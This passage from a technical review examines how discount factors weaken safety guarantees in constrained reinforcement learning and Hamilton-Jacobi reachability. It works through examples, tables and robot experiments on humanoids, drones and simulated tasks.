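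Both the proof and the constraint have this weakness. With these numbers, the constraint allows a discounted total of about 0.005 unsafe steps. A drone that acts 100 times a second could enter the danger zone for one step on every flight, 5.3 seconds after take-off, and stay within that total. But a violation on the first step must have a probability below 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the limit the designer asked for.

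To restore the guarantee, Mestres and colleagues suggest replacing the constant δ/(N+1) with

δγ^N(1−γ) / (1−γ^(N+1)).

In the same example, the constant falls by a factor of about 2,300, from 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁸. The tightened constraint simplifies to E[Σ γ^t U_t] ≤ δγ^N, so the expected discounted total of unsafe steps may be at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁶.

Few realistic problems have a policy that satisfies this constraint. If an obstacle appears right next to the drone at take-off once in 100,000 flights, no policy can meet the constraint, even though a violation rate of 0.001 per cent is far below the 5 per cent the designer accepts. Checking compliance is also much harder. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of a violation is below 5 per cent, an engineer needs 59 flights without one. For a limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, the engineer needs about 1.4 million.

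A larger discount factor makes the tightening far cheaper. The table keeps δ = 0.05 and N = 1,000.

| Discount factor | κ | Bound without tightening | Tightened constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2,314 | none | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.999 | 1.72 | 8.6% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.9999 | 1.05 | 5.3% | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

### Experiments on a humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone in simulation, then ran them on the real robots without further training. Their algorithm computes the update from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning method, and keeps it if it is compatible with the safety constraint. Otherwise, the algorithm uses the closest compatible direction.

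| | Humanoid | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated violation probability δ | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Control frequency | 50 Hz | 100 Hz |
| Episode length | 10 s (500 steps) | 10 s (1,000 steps) |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Safety requirement | walking: base at least 0.67 m high, limited tilt, balanced feet; squatting: base at least 0.4 m high; crawling: base and head at most 0.2 m high | at least 0.1 m from obstacles and the arena's edge |

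Mestres and colleagues trained for about 520 million to 790 million simulated steps per task and repeated the training with five random seeds. They plot the violation rates as curves without stating the values. The new algorithm violated the constraints less often than plain PPO on all the tasks, and earned comparable reward on walking and on the drone task. On squatting, it was safer and earned more reward than Constrained Policy Optimization, a 2017 method with its own worst-case bound that depends on γ. It was also safer than a version of PPO that adjusts its safety penalty automatically, and earned about the same reward. PPO with a fixed penalty did as well when the penalty was the right size, but that size varied by task. On the real drone, the policy avoided two approaching obstacles and stayed inside the arena.

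The theorem does not explain these results. For the humanoid, κ is about 30, so the bound on the violation probability is 3, and for the drone it is 116. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed. They also say that the experiments used fewer trial runs per update than the theory requires and relied on estimates whose bias they cannot tightly bound.

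The training procedure may explain the gap. The algorithm estimates the constraint from segments of 24 or 32 steps, so most segments must begin partway through an episode. It sums the discounted costs from each state to the end of its segment, then averages these sums over all the states. A violation nine seconds into a flight therefore counts about as much as one in the first second. Meeting the constraint on this average limits the share of unsafe steps to roughly δ/(N+1). By the union bound, this limits the violation probability to roughly δ, without the factor κ. The robots may therefore have trained under something close to the undiscounted constraint, even though γ was 0.99.

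Mestres and colleagues could also have constrained the violation probability directly, because their theory allows a cost that depends on whether the whole trajectory was safe. But they found that this tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is sparse. In practice, they also smoothed the cost so that the credit for a safe step shrinks as the robot approaches the edge of the safe region.

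### Checking the risk at every step

Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, limit a discounted probability at every step instead of only at the start. Their agent must adapt to a task it does not know in advance, such as running forwards or running backwards, so its state includes a belief about the task. They define the safety value of a state and action as the probability that the agent never violates the constraint if it takes that action and then follows a given policy.

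The Bellman equation for this value is generally not a contraction. Li and colleagues therefore introduce a safety discount factor γ_h, separate from the one for reward, and use

(1−γ_h) × Σ γ_h^t × P(safe through step t).

This is the same weighted average that appears in SAILR's equivalence. They prove that its Bellman update is a contraction and that, for any fixed policy, the value converges to the probability of staying safe forever as γ_h approaches 1. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and convergence can be slow. The machine that fails with probability 0.0001 per step has no chance of staying safe forever, but its discounted safety value is 0.99 at γ_h = 0.99, 0.5 at γ_h = 0.9999, and 0.09 at γ_h = 0.99999. Because the value equals one minus a discounted failure probability, it can overestimate the probability of staying safe forever but never underestimate it.

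Li and colleagues partly avoid this problem by having the agent check the safety value before each action. If the value is below 1 − δ, a separate safety policy chooses the action. Discounting therefore restarts from the current step at each check, so a long mission does not by itself prevent the agent from detecting a failure near its end.

Whether the check blocks an action now depends on the delay between the point of no return and the failure. Suppose γ_h = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, and an action makes failure unavoidable n steps later. Its safety value is 1 − 0.99^n, so the check blocks the action only if n is 458 or less. For a running robot that acts 50 times a second, 458 steps is about nine seconds, which is probably ample. A chemical plant that overheats over several hours could pass the point of no return without triggering the check, unless its controller acts only every minute or so.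 Small risks can also still add up. The machine with the constant risk passes the check at every step but has a 63 per cent chance of failing within 10,000 steps.

Li and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a limit on its speed. In one set of tasks, the robot had to track a target speed between 0 and 3 while staying below 1.5, so the reward and the constraint sometimes conflicted. The new method kept violations near zero across 30 test tasks, and Li and colleagues describe its returns as competitive. A baseline that limited the expected cumulative cost reduced violations but did not bring them close to zero. The comparison used three random seeds. The two methods differed in both the form of the constraint and the check before each action, so the effects of these differences cannot be separated. The theory assumes exact values and beliefs, but the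 experiments approximated both with neural networks, so the check carried no formal guarantee in practice.

### Chance constraints on the total cost

Lu and Yi limit the probability that the total cost of a run is too high. Their chance constraint is

P(c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ,

where d is a budget for the discounted cost. Discounting still affects which runs count as violations. If the only cost is 1 on failure at time T, the total is γ^T, and the run exceeds the budget only when γ^T > d. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, failures from step 459 onwards do not count.

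In this formulation, however, the designer can cancel the effect of discounting at any discount factor by choosing the budget d. If d is just below γ^N, a run exceeds the budget exactly when it fails by step N, so the constraint limits the probability of failure during the mission to δ. A limit on the expected cost has to be stricter to give the same guarantee. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the total exceeds d is at most the expected total divided by d, so the designer has to set the limit at δd. With d = γ^N, that is δγ^N, the same severe limit as in the tightened constraint of Mestres and colleagues.

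A chance constraint depends on the whole trajectory, so the linear program no longer works. Lu and Yi instead track the remaining budget, subtracting the discounted cost of each step. The violation probability then depends only on the current state, the remaining budget and the time. It satisfies a Bellman equation with a fixed end point, which the algorithm solves backwards. They call the result a Bellman distributional certificate. To keep the certificate sound, they round the budget down and the costs up, and set aside an allowance for costs beyond the end point.

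When the transition probabilities are unknown, the algorithm estimates them from samples and uses the worst case within a confidence region at each step. One region for each state and action serves every policy, so the designer can search for the best policy without collecting new data to certify each candidate. The number of samples needed is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to

(number of states × number of actions) × [1/((1−γ)³ε²) + 1/((1−γ)ρ²)],

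where ε is the permitted loss of return and ρ is the margin by which the best policy in the comparison stays below δ. Lu and Yi prove a matching lower bound.

The guarantee requires strong assumptions. There must be finitely many states and actions, and each action may lead to only a limited number of next states. The learner must know the costs and be able to sample from any state and action. It also needs a solver that finds a near-optimal deterministic policy among those that pass the certificate, and Lu and Yi do not claim that such a solver runs in reasonable time. Their second algorithm learns randomised policies from ordinary trial runs and checks the result on fresh ones. However, it guarantees only an approximate stationary point and may end without accepting any policy.

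Rounding also makes it harder to certify policies against rare, late failures. A 1,000-step mission at γ = 0.99 needs a budget of d = 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. At the settings in the sample bound, the allowance for late costs is 7.8 × 10⁻⁵, which exceeds that budget. The remaining budget is therefore negative from the start, and every policy fails the certificate. Avoiding this requires ε below about 0.0003, which makes the number of samples very large.

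Lu and Yi tested the first algorithm on a battery in a standard model of a power grid, the IEEE 14-bus system. The constraint allowed the discounted overload of the transmission lines to exceed its budget with probability at most 0.15. With 5,000 samples for each state and action, all 60 trials found the best policy that met the constraint, with a return of 4.464. The alternative, which uses Markov's inequality to limit the expected cost, found no acceptable policy with up to 10,000 samples. Even with exact transition probabilities, its best return was 4.455. In this test, the chance constraint raised the return by only about 0.2 per cent, and its larger advantage was that it needed less data.

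### A higher discount factor for cost than for reward

Cost and reward can have different discount factors. *FISAR* (Sun, Kim and How, 2020) uses the same one for both only to simplify the notation. The paper also notes that a cost of 1 for each violation, with γ = 1 and a finite horizon, can express the requirement that no step violates the constraint.

Using a higher discount factor for cost than for reward helps when failures develop more slowly than the rewards the agent has to plan for. In a 1,000-step flight, steering towards a nearby target may need an effective horizon of only 100 steps. Keeping γ = 0.99 for reward and using 0.999 for cost reduces κ from 2,314 to 1.72. The agent then learns its task over the shorter horizon, while its safety limit covers most of the flight. The change helps little when the agent checks the risk at every step and failures follow soon after the point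 of no return.

The cost estimates must also cover enough future steps. In the 24-step segments that Mestres and colleagues used, the last cost has a weight of 0.79 at γ = 0.99 and 0.98 at γ = 0.999, so raising γ would hardly change what the agent learns from such short segments. To benefit from a higher γ, the algorithm would need longer segments or a learned estimate of the costs after them. There is little direct evidence on which γ to choose. Mestres and colleagues report that a γ below one, together with the smoothed cost, worked better in practice, but they give no figures for the comparison.

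Using separate discount factors for reward and cost also changes the best policy. Many algorithms handle the constraint by subtracting the cost, multiplied by a weight λ, from the reward. With factors of 0.99 for reward and 0.999 for cost, the weight of cost relative to reward at step t is λ × (0.999/0.99)^t, which doubles about every 77 steps. The best policy may therefore have to become more cautious as the episode goes on. A policy that sees only the robot's physical state cannot do this, so the agent may also need the elapsed time as an input.

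## The discounted safety Bellman equation

A cost that is 1 on failure and 0 otherwise doesn't measure how close the system came to failing. Control engineers often use a safety margin ℓ instead, which is positive while the system is safe, negative once it has failed, and increases with distance from failure. For a car, ℓ could be the distance to the nearest obstacle. A run is unsafe if the system fails even once, so its score is its smallest margin, not the sum over its steps.

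Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the branch of control theory that works with this score. The value V(s) of a state s is the worst margin the system reaches from s under the best choice of controls. If V(s) is positive, some choice of controls avoids failure forever, and V(s) measures how much room the controller has to spare. If it is negative, the system will fail whatever the controller does. Many versions also include an opponent who chooses disturbances, such as gusts of wind, so that the guarantee covers the worst case.

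*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) describes how engineers use this value. A learned controller drives the robot while the value is above a threshold, and a safe backup controller takes over when the value drops below it. If an unsafe state has a positive value, the backup may take over too late.

The traditional way to compute V is to solve a partial differential equation on a grid of states. The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. A humanoid robot's controller may take in more than a hundred numbers at each step, so researchers have turned to reinforcement learning.

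### Why the update needs a discount factor

Write V′ for the value at the next state under the best action. The undiscounted Bellman equation is

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), V′}.

The worst safety margin from now on is the smaller of the current margin, ℓ(s), and the worst margin later. The update based on this rule is not a contraction, because if two estimates of the later margin are both below ℓ(s), taking the minimum leaves them unchanged and the difference between them does not shrink.

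The same problem occurs when a robot stands still, as in the factory floor example. If its margin is 1, the equation becomes V = min{1, V}, and every number up to 1 solves it. The correct solution this time is the largest one, 1. An algorithm that starts from a guess of −1 stays there, so it treats a safe robot as one that cannot avoid failure.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues proposed the standard repair in 2019. Their equation is

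V(s) = (1−γ) × ℓ(s) + γ × min{ℓ(s), V′}.

With probability 1−γ the imaginary clock stops immediately and only the current margin counts; otherwise the undiscounted equation applies. Multiplying by γ makes the update a contraction, as in the max-min equation of Pan and colleagues. For the robot that stands still, the only solution is now 1. Fisac and colleagues applied the equation to a simulated lunar lander and to a running robot with 18 state variables, three times as many as a grid can handle.

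The solution of the discounted equation is never below the true value V, because discounting averages the true value with the current margin, which can't be lower than the worst margin from now on. Every state with a positive true value keeps a positive value, but some unsafe states get one too. A positive discounted value therefore doesn't prove that a state is safe, though a negative one does prove that failure is unavoidable.

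### How far ahead the value can warn

Suppose the margin is +1 for k steps and −1 from then on, whatever the controller does. At the moment of failure the value is −1. One step earlier it is (1−γ) × 1 + γ × (−1) = 1 − 2γ. Each further step back multiplies the distance from 1 by γ, so k steps before failure

V = 1 − 2γ^k.

The true value is −1 at every step before failure. At γ = 0.99, however, the discounted value is positive 69 or more steps before failure, and at 200 steps it is 0.73, which looks like a comfortable margin. At γ = 0.999, the discounted value is positive only at 693 or more steps before failure.

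The cut-off also depends on how negative the margin becomes. If the margin is +1 before failure and −b afterwards, a doomed state k steps before failure has the value 1 − (1+b)γ^k. The table gives the smallest k for which this value is positive.

| Discount factor | Margin −0.1 at failure | Margin −1 at failure | Margin −100 at failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 69 | 460 |
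| 0.999 | 96 | 693 | 4,613 |
| 0.9999 | 954 | 6,932 | 46,149 |

A designer who measures the margin as a distance can easily end up in the first column. If a car drives with a metre to spare and then clips a kerb by ten centimetres, its failure margin is only −0.1, and at γ = 0.99 the value gives less than ten steps of warning. It helps to make the failure margin a hundred times larger in magnitude than the usual safe margin, but the warning time grows only with the logarithm of b.

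The cut-off, like Li and colleagues' check at every step, does harm only when the system passes the point of no return long before it fails. An aircraft without enough fuel to reach any runway may keep flying for an hour before its tanks run dry. With one step per second and margins of ±1, the value at γ = 0.99 turns negative only 68 seconds before they do.

The error can also change what the controller does. Suppose a robot must choose between a narrow passage, where it stays safe forever with a margin of 0.1, and a wide ramp, where the margin is 1 until a drop after 100 steps and −1 after that. The robot cannot turn round on the ramp. The true values are 0.1 for the passage and −1 for the ramp. At γ = 0.99, the discounted values are 0.1 and 0.27, so a controller that maximises the discounted value takes the ramp.

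Randomness causes a separate problem because the update averages the possible next values. Suppose a state has a margin of 1, and the robot has a 90 per cent chance of staying at 1 forever and a 10 per cent chance of falling to −1. The average is 0.8, so the state looks safe at every γ, including 1. Ganai and colleagues warn that an expected worst margin is of little use for hard constraints. For random systems, they describe a version that replaces the margin with an indicator of failure, which makes the undiscounted value a probability of failure. Discounting this version gives the discounted failure probability again.

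### The reach-avoid version errs the other way

The reach-avoid equation of Hsu and colleagues builds on the same idea. It needs a second margin m(s), positive inside the target and negative outside. Without discounting, the value is positive exactly when the controller can reach the target before failing. With signs arranged so that positive means success, the discounted equation is

V(s) = (1−γ) × min{m(s), ℓ(s)} + γ × min{ℓ(s), max{m(s), V′}}.

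Now take the same numbers. The robot is safe throughout, with ℓ = 1. Its target margin is −1 for k steps, and then it arrives and the margin becomes +1. On arrival the value is 1, and each step back multiplies the distance from −1 by γ, which gives

V = 2γ^k − 1.

This is the reverse of the safety example. At γ = 0.99, the value is negative for every state 69 or more steps from the target, although the robot would reach the target safely from all of them. At γ = 0.999, the same error starts at 693 steps.

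Hsu and colleagues state that, for any γ, the set of states with a positive discounted value under-approximates the true reach-avoid set, and that it grows towards the true set as γ approaches 1. The first claim holds because discounting averages the true value with min{m(s), ℓ(s)}, the robot's score if the run stops now. The true value is the best score over all possible stopping times, so it is at least this high, and the average cannot exceed it. A positive discounted value therefore implies a positive true value at every γ. The sets converge only under an extra technical condition, which rules out flat stretches of V along the boundary.

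As with discounted probabilities, the direction of the error depends on how the equation counts runs that the clock ends early. The safety equation counts them as safe, and the reach-avoid equation counts them as unsuccessful.

A designer can use this difference by choosing a target region where a simple controller keeps the robot safe, as Yun and colleagues do. A positive reach-avoid value then proves that the robot can stay safe forever, but the method wrongly flags some safe states far from the region as unsafe.

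This soundness holds for the exact solution of the equation, which a neural network only approximates. Hsu and colleagues measured how often their networks predicted a safe arrival that the learned policy did not achieve. These false-success rates were 6.6 and 7.9 per cent for two simulated cars, 20 per cent for a lunar lander, and 23.3 per cent for a pursuit game between two cars. The errors came from the learning rather than from discounting, which only makes the exact value more cautious.

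Hsu and colleagues therefore check the network's output before using it. Before each action, they simulate the learned policy from the resulting state and allow the action only if the simulated run arrives safely. For the two cars, this reduced the false-success rate to zero, as it must when the simulator is accurate. A finite simulation can confirm a safe arrival but cannot show that a robot will never fail, so the same check would not work for the safety equation.

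### A condition for the right sign

A large enough γ makes the sign correct if there is a limit on how long the task can take. So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for RC-PPO, the deterministic method that Pan and colleagues later used as a baseline. RC-PPO records in the state whether the robot has already failed, so a single goal margin covers both arrival and safety. Suppose this margin is at least ε at the goal and never below −G elsewhere. Then every run that reaches the goal within T steps gets a value with the correct sign if

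γ^T / (1−γ^T) > G/ε.

The proof uses the worst case, in which the margin is −G at every step before the run reaches the goal. The value at the start is then at least −(1−γ^T)G + γ^T ε, and the condition makes this bound positive. (A minus sign is missing from the last lines of the paper's proof, but the condition is right.) Runs that never reach the goal have a negative value at any γ, so the sign is correct for them too.

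For a 500-step task with G = ε, the condition becomes γ^500 > 1/2, so γ must exceed about 0.9986. At γ = 0.99, where γ^500 is 0.0066, the margin at the goal would have to be more than 151 times G.

So and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and set the goal margin to 300 to create such a gap. This has little effect as the paper defines the method, because RC-PPO's combined margin is the smallest of three numbers, which are the margin for being at the goal, a constant C that changes sign if the robot has failed, and the remaining cost budget. Raising the first to 300 has no effect once another is smaller. The paper sets C to the largest distance-like score outside the goal, so ε cannot exceed C, while G is at least C. The ratio G/ε is therefore at least 1, and at γ = 0.99 the theorem covers tasks of at most 68 steps, or fewer if the robot arrives with little of its budget left. The algorithm looks for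 the smallest budget with which the robot can succeed, and discounting makes it overestimate that budget, so the error is on the cautious side.

Suppose every doomed state fails within T steps, and the margin never exceeds a before failure and reaches −b or lower at failure. By the same argument, the solution to the safety equation then has the correct sign when γ^T > a/(a+b). With a = b = 1, this gives the 69-step cut-off again. T is hard to find because the designer must limit how long a doomed system can run before it fails, and a slow leak or a draining battery can make that time very long. Some other discounted value functions have the correct sign at any γ, but the equation of Fisac and colleagues needs this condition.

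### Raising γ during training

The usual remedy is to anneal γ, starting low and raising it towards one during training. Hsu and colleagues started at 0.8 and halved the gap between γ and one at regular intervals until γ reached 0.999999. At that value, the cut-off in the ±1 example is about 693,000 steps. When they started at 0.99 instead, convergence was extremely slow and the network failed to learn the value function well.

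The stationary robot shows why the order matters. If the initial guess for its value is −1, the guess after n updates is 1 − 2γ^n. It becomes positive after 4 updates at γ = 0.8, after 69 at 0.99, and after about 693,000 at 0.999999. Correcting a false alarm takes as many updates as the number of steps at which a real danger becomes too distant to make the value negative. Annealing corrects the large errors while γ is low, so each later stage starts from a nearly correct answer. It does not help with errors the network makes late in training, when γ is close to one and updates barely correct them.

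Starting from an optimistic guess avoids the slow correction. If the initial guess is 2, one update brings it to exactly 1. But every state from which failure is unavoidable also starts with a safe value, and keeps it until updates propagate the failure back to it. An undertrained network therefore makes the same kind of error as a γ that is too low.

Even with annealing, the guarantee depends on a limit that training never quite reaches. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) still use the equation in this form to cap the value of a task, so the agent gains nothing from reward that its safety value does not support. They report near-zero safety violations in simulated control tasks. However, they identify the states with a nonnegative safety value as the policy's safe set only as γ approaches 1. Their equation also averages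 over random next states, so a state with a 10 per cent chance of failure can still have a value of 0.8 in that limit.

### Random windows instead of single steps

In the equation of Fisac and colleagues, bringing γ closer to one makes the solution more accurate but the updates slower to converge. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses separate parameters to control accuracy and convergence speed. Its method learns the safety value of a fixed policy, such as a walking controller, from recorded runs.

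For each training state, the algorithm looks at a window of n steps from the recorded run. The length n is random, because after each step the window continues with probability λ. Its average length is 1/(1−λ), or 100 steps at λ = 0.99. The algorithm takes the smallest margin in the window. With probability δ^n, it also includes the current estimate of the value at the end of the window. The training target is therefore

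- min{ℓ_t, …, ℓ_(t+n−1), V(s_(t+n))} with probability δ^n
- min{ℓ_t, …, ℓ_(t+n−1)} otherwise.

The update is a contraction because the current estimate enters only some of the targets. Two different guesses can lead to different results only when the algorithm uses the estimate at the end of the window, so each update multiplies the gap between them by at most the average of δ^n, which is

δ(1−λ) / (1−λδ).

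At λ = δ = 0.99 this is about 0.5, so each update roughly halves the error, whereas a one-step update at γ = 0.99 removes only 1 per cent of it.

Accuracy improves as λ approaches 1, because a longer window is more likely to include the failure. Chen and colleagues prove that the solution converges to the undiscounted value in this limit for any fixed δ below one. In the ±1 example with λ = δ = 0.99, the exact solution k steps before failure is 1 − 2 × 0.99^k × (1 + 0.01k), which turns positive at k = 167 instead of 69. At λ = 0.999 and δ = 0.99, the cut-off is about 800 steps, and each update still leaves only 9 per cent of the error. The one-step equation would need γ of about 0.999 for the same cut-off, and each update would leave 99.9 per cent of the error.

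The drawback is that the method needs longer recordings as λ approaches 1. At λ = 0.999 the average window is 1,000 steps, and in the limit the algorithm needs complete runs and no longer uses its own estimates. For any λ below 1, the solution still errs in the same direction as before. Ignoring what happens after the window is equivalent to assuming that nothing worse will happen, so some states from which failure is unavoidable still get a positive value.

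### Tests on a simulated humanoid

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot whose simulated version has 37 joints. Its tasks were walking on flat ground, walking on slopes and stairs, and avoiding balls thrown at it. A random disturbance at the start of each episode pushed the robot towards danger. The margins for balance resemble the ±1 example, since an upright robot has a margin of 1 and one lying on its side has a margin of −1.

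The main measure is temporal recall, the time from the first warning to the failure as a percentage of the time from the start of the episode to the failure. A value function that warns from the first step scores 100 per cent. The second measure in the table is the share of doomed states that the value function classifies as safe. The baseline is the one-step discounted equation with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99, and the new method uses λ = δ = 0.99.

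| Simulated task | Recall, baseline | Recall, λ-Reachability | Doomed states passed as safe, baseline | Doomed states passed as safe, λ-Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 22.05% | 99.98% | 49.31% | 0.21% |
| Rough ground | 21.94% | 97.92% | 59.68% | 6.49% |
| Thrown balls | 22.61% | 99.40% | 60.47% | 6.12% |

Neither measure penalises false alarms, so a value function that classified every state as unsafe would get a perfect score on both. The average squared error of the value, which does penalise them, fell from 1.04 to 0.09 on flat ground, so the improvement there is real. In the task with thrown balls, it fell only from 0.18 to 0.13.

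A third method trained a network to predict the worst margin in the rest of each recorded run, without a Bellman equation or a discount factor. Its recall was above 99 per cent on all three tasks. Chen and colleagues treat it as an ideal reference, because complete runs with reliable labels are hard to obtain outside controlled tests. For their own labels, they assume that a robot that is safe at the end of an episode stays safe afterwards.

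### Discounting or slow learning

The baseline's poor results may be due more to its one-step update than to discounting. With one-step updates, information about a fall moves back one time step at a time. The simulated training lasted 2,000 steps and took its targets from a slowly changing copy of the network, which moved 5 per cent of the way towards the current network every 10 steps. Those 200 moves were enough to replace the copy about ten times. By this rough count, information about a fall moved back only about ten time steps, though a neural network can carry it further by generalising between similar states.

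The paper's tests with other values of λ do not show which of the two explanations is correct. At λ = 0, the method did almost as badly as the baseline. Chen and colleagues describe this version as a one-step update with γ = 1, which would mean that discounting could not explain its poor results. However, δ was still 0.99, so with a one-step window the average target is 0.99 × min{ℓ, V′} + 0.01 × ℓ. This is exactly the discounted equation at γ = 0.99, so discounting could still explain the poor results.

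Other settings from the same tests do separate them, at least roughly. In the ±1 example, swapping λ and δ leaves the exact solution unchanged, and lowering either to 0.5 returns the cut-off to almost where it is in the one-step equation. The table compares such settings on flat ground, with cut-offs and error factors calculated for windows of unlimited length.

| Setting | Average window | Cut-off in the ±1 example | Error left after each update | Temporal recall |
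|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, final γ = 0.99 | 1 step | 69 steps | 99% | 22% |
| λ = 0, δ = 0.99 | 1 step | 69 steps | 99% | 26% |
| λ = 0.5, δ = 0.99 | 2 steps | 70 steps | 98% | 57% |
| λ = 0.99, δ = 0.5 | 100 steps | 70 steps | 1% | 82% |
| λ = 0.99, δ = 0.99 | 100 steps | 167 steps | 50% | 100% |

The first four settings have nearly the same attenuation in this example, yet recall rises from 22 to 82 per cent as the windows get longer, so slow learning seems to explain most of the gap. The last rise, from 82 to almost 100 per cent, coincides with a higher δ and a longer cut-off, so attenuation is the more likely explanation for it. This evidence is only indirect, because real margins change gradually and the experiments limited windows to 200 steps. That limit shortens the cut-off for δ = 0.5 to a little under 60 steps, which makes its advantage over the baseline more striking.

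The falls also seem to have happened quickly. When Chen and colleagues limited the windows to 50 steps, recall on flat ground stayed at 99.98 per cent. If most falls came within about 70 steps of the disturbance, a well-trained one-step value at γ = 0.99 would have detected most of them. The paper does not report a direct test of this, which would involve training the baseline until it converged and then measuring the remaining error.

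### Tests on the real robot

For the hardware tests, Chen and colleagues trained the value functions in simulation and applied them to recordings of a real 29-joint G1 robot. In one task, they pushed the robot while it walked on flat ground. In the other, they threw balls at it and tracked the ball with a motion-capture system.

| Method | Recall, flat ground | Recall, thrown balls |
|---|---|---|
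| Baseline, final γ = 0.99 | 62% | 14% |
| λ = 0 | 74% | 41% |
| λ = 0.5 | 84% | 49% |
| λ = 0.95 | 82% | 72% |
| λ = 0.99 | 81% | 74% |
| Trained on complete runs | 84% | 80% |

The longest windows worked best for the thrown balls, but on flat ground λ = 0.5, with an average window of two steps, did slightly better than the other settings. Chen and colleagues suggest that long windows rely on a predictable future. A ball's path is smooth and easy to predict, whereas the robot's balance sensors are noisy and the real robot does not move exactly like the simulated one. They recommend choosing λ so that the average window matches the usual time to failure. The differences between the λ settings on flat ground are small compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 5 to 12 percentage points for λ of 0.5 and above), so the ranking may be due to chance.

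The gap between the baseline and the new method on the real robot is also hard to interpret, because in these tests λ-Reachability was trained with additional loss terms, including one that directly rewarded the correct sign, while the baseline used only the squared error. The baseline and λ = 0 both use one-step updates and solve the same equation at a final γ of 0.99, yet the baseline's recall was 62 per cent on flat ground and 14 per cent for the thrown balls, compared with 74 and 41 per cent for λ = 0. These differences must come from the extra terms and other details of training, such as the use of two networks instead of one. At λ = 0.99, the value function still classified as safe 20 per cent of the doomed states on flat ground and 31 per cent of those with thrown balls.

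## Value functions whose sign is exact at any discount factor

The equation of Fisac and colleagues can give an unsafe state a positive value because it averages the future margin with the current one. Multiplying the future margin by γ^t instead preserves its sign, because γ^t is positive. The sign of the value is then correct at every γ between 0 and 1, so there is no need to raise γ during training. However, discounting still shrinks the value, and a neural network may not be accurate enough to get the sign of a very small value right.

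### Why the sign survives

Suppose a robot only has to reach a target, and the target margin m is positive inside the target and zero or negative outside. Let V(s) be the highest score γ^t × m(s_t) that the robot can achieve from s, over all choices of controls and all steps t. If the robot can be inside the target at step T, V(s) is at least γ^T × m(s_T), which is positive. If it can never get inside, every score is zero or negative, so V(s) is too. V is therefore positive at exactly the states from which the robot can reach the target.

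The Bellman equation is

V(s) = max{m(s), γV′},

where V′ is again the value at the next state under the best action. Multiplying by γ makes the update a contraction, as in the max-min equation of Pan and colleagues, because taking the maximum with m(s) cannot undo the narrowing.

Li, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same two properties for reaching a target safely against worst-case disturbances. Their equation is

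V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max{m(s), γV′}},

where V′ now also assumes the worst disturbance. A run scores above zero only if γ^t × m is positive on arrival and γ^τ × ℓ is positive at every step τ up to then, so the positive states are exactly the reach-avoid set. (The task ends on arrival. Staying in the target afterwards is a stabilise-avoid problem.)

In the earlier example of a robot that arrives safely after k steps, with margins of ±1, Hsu and colleagues' equation gives 2γ^k − 1 and the new equation gives γ^k. At γ = 0.99 and k = 200, the values are −0.73 and 0.13, so only the new equation gives the correct sign.

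However, the value no longer measures the margin. At γ = 0.99, a value of 0.1 could mean that the robot arrives immediately with a margin of 0.1 or after 229 steps with a margin of 1. An engineer who has a backup controller take over when the value falls below a threshold cannot distinguish these cases.

### Safe states at exactly zero

If the robot only has to avoid failure, the value is the smallest discounted margin under the best controls, and the equation becomes V(s) = min{ℓ(s), γV′}. Suppose the robot stands still with a margin of 1 and γ = 0.99. Its discounted margins are 1, 0.99, 0.98 and so on, approaching zero without reaching it. The value is their greatest lower bound, which is exactly 0. Every run that stays safe forever also has a value of 0, as long as its margins are bounded.

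A run whose margin falls to −b after k steps scores at most −bγ^k, which is negative. For a doomed state to have a negative value, there must also be a limit on how long the controller can postpone failure. This holds when the dynamics are continuous and the controls come from a closed, bounded set. Safe states then have value 0, and doomed states have negative values. Li and colleagues (2022) prove this by setting the target margin to −1 everywhere, so that there is no target to reach.

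At γ = 0.99, a state that fails with a margin of −1 after 200 steps has a value of −0.13, whereas Fisac and colleagues' equation gives 0.73. The controller that preferred the wide ramp to the narrow passage now correctly chooses the passage, because the ramp scores −0.37 and the passage scores 0. But a passage with ten times as much room would also score 0, so a controller cannot use the value to choose between safe routes.

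In a test with three simulated carts, Li and colleagues (2022) sampled 1,000 states that their network classified as safe. The learned controller kept the system within its constraints for 600 steps from 79.2 per cent of them. The other states may have been impossible to keep safe, or the controller may have made mistakes. The network had to be larger than the one for the reach-avoid version of the problem.

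### From approximate sets to exact ones

In earlier work on discounted margins, the sign of the value function was not exact at every discount factor. Akametalu and colleagues introduced the minimum discounted reward formulation, which scores a run by its lowest discounted reward and has a contractive update. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the safe set from this formulation can be too large or too small, and becomes exact only as discounting vanishes. They attribute the error to the low weight of late failures.

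Multiplying a margin by a small positive weight doesn't change its sign, so if the set is inexact, zero on the discounted scale no longer marks the edge of failure. Shifting the scale has this effect. Suppose a designer subtracts 1 from every margin in the ±1 example, so that none is positive, then discounts them and adds 1 back. A state k steps before failure scores 1 − 2γ^k, the same value as in Fisac and colleagues' equation.

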